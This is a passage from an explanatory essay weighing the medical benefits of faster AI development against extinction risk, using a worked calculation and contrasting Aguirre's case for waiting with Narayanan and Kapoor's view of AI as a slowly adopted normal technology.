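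Mathematics seemed well suited to specialised systems because a computer can check each step of a proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years later, developers of general models were solving long-standing problems. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

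None of this has cured anyone yet. A proof is finished once somebody has checked it, but a drug still has to go through years of trials in people. The case for hurrying depends on how many lives general models would eventually save, which nobody knows, though it is possible to work out what would have to be true. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that waiting ten years for more powerful AI meant forgoing a 1% reduction in deaths throughout that time:

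lives lost by waiting = 60 million × 10 × 0.01 = 6 million

That is 0.075% of the eight billion people alive. By this crude count, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the AI would have prevented 20% of deaths, the threshold rises to 1.5 percentage points. Many people who work on AI safety think the danger is much greater than that, so for them Aguirre's asymmetry holds even under optimistic assumptions about medicine.

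The calculation assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If less careful developers carried on, or nobody used the time well, patients would suffer from the delay with no gain in safety. Aguirre writes that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits after a wait, and the exceptions are the people who would die in the meantime.

A single hospital faces a different choice, because its decisions have almost no effect on when stronger models arrive. The scheduling firm's $1 million a year paid for only about eight minutes of frontier research. If a frontier model would clearly help a hospital's patients more than any alternative, refusing to use it would leave them with worse care and barely slow AI development.

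### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that stronger models would bring benefits quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each step can happen only so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They consider this the most likely course but don't claim to be certain.

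Electric motors show why a new technology can take so long to raise productivity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. Productivity rose much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

Much of the evidence from hospitals fits the view that changing how staff work with an AI tool would help more than improving its model. For example, doctors at UCLA left the Nabla scribe unused in most visits, and Penda's clinical officers seldom fully followed the AI's serious warnings.

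People can clearly adopt chatbots much faster than they adopted electric motors. More than 80% of doctors now use AI in their work, according to Spichak, only four years after ChatGPT appeared. But Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to say any of these systems improves patients' health. Mathematics is a clearer exception to the slow pattern seen with electric motors, because a correct proof does not require an institution to reorganise.

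If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine, Aguirre is right that people would lose little in the near term by waiting for stronger models. But Narayanan and Kapoor differ from him on policy. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and that these would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Under either view, people doing applied work now can get large gains from models that already exist. Most of the work is choosing the right task, fitting the system into people's routines (as Penda did by coaching its staff), and measuring the results.
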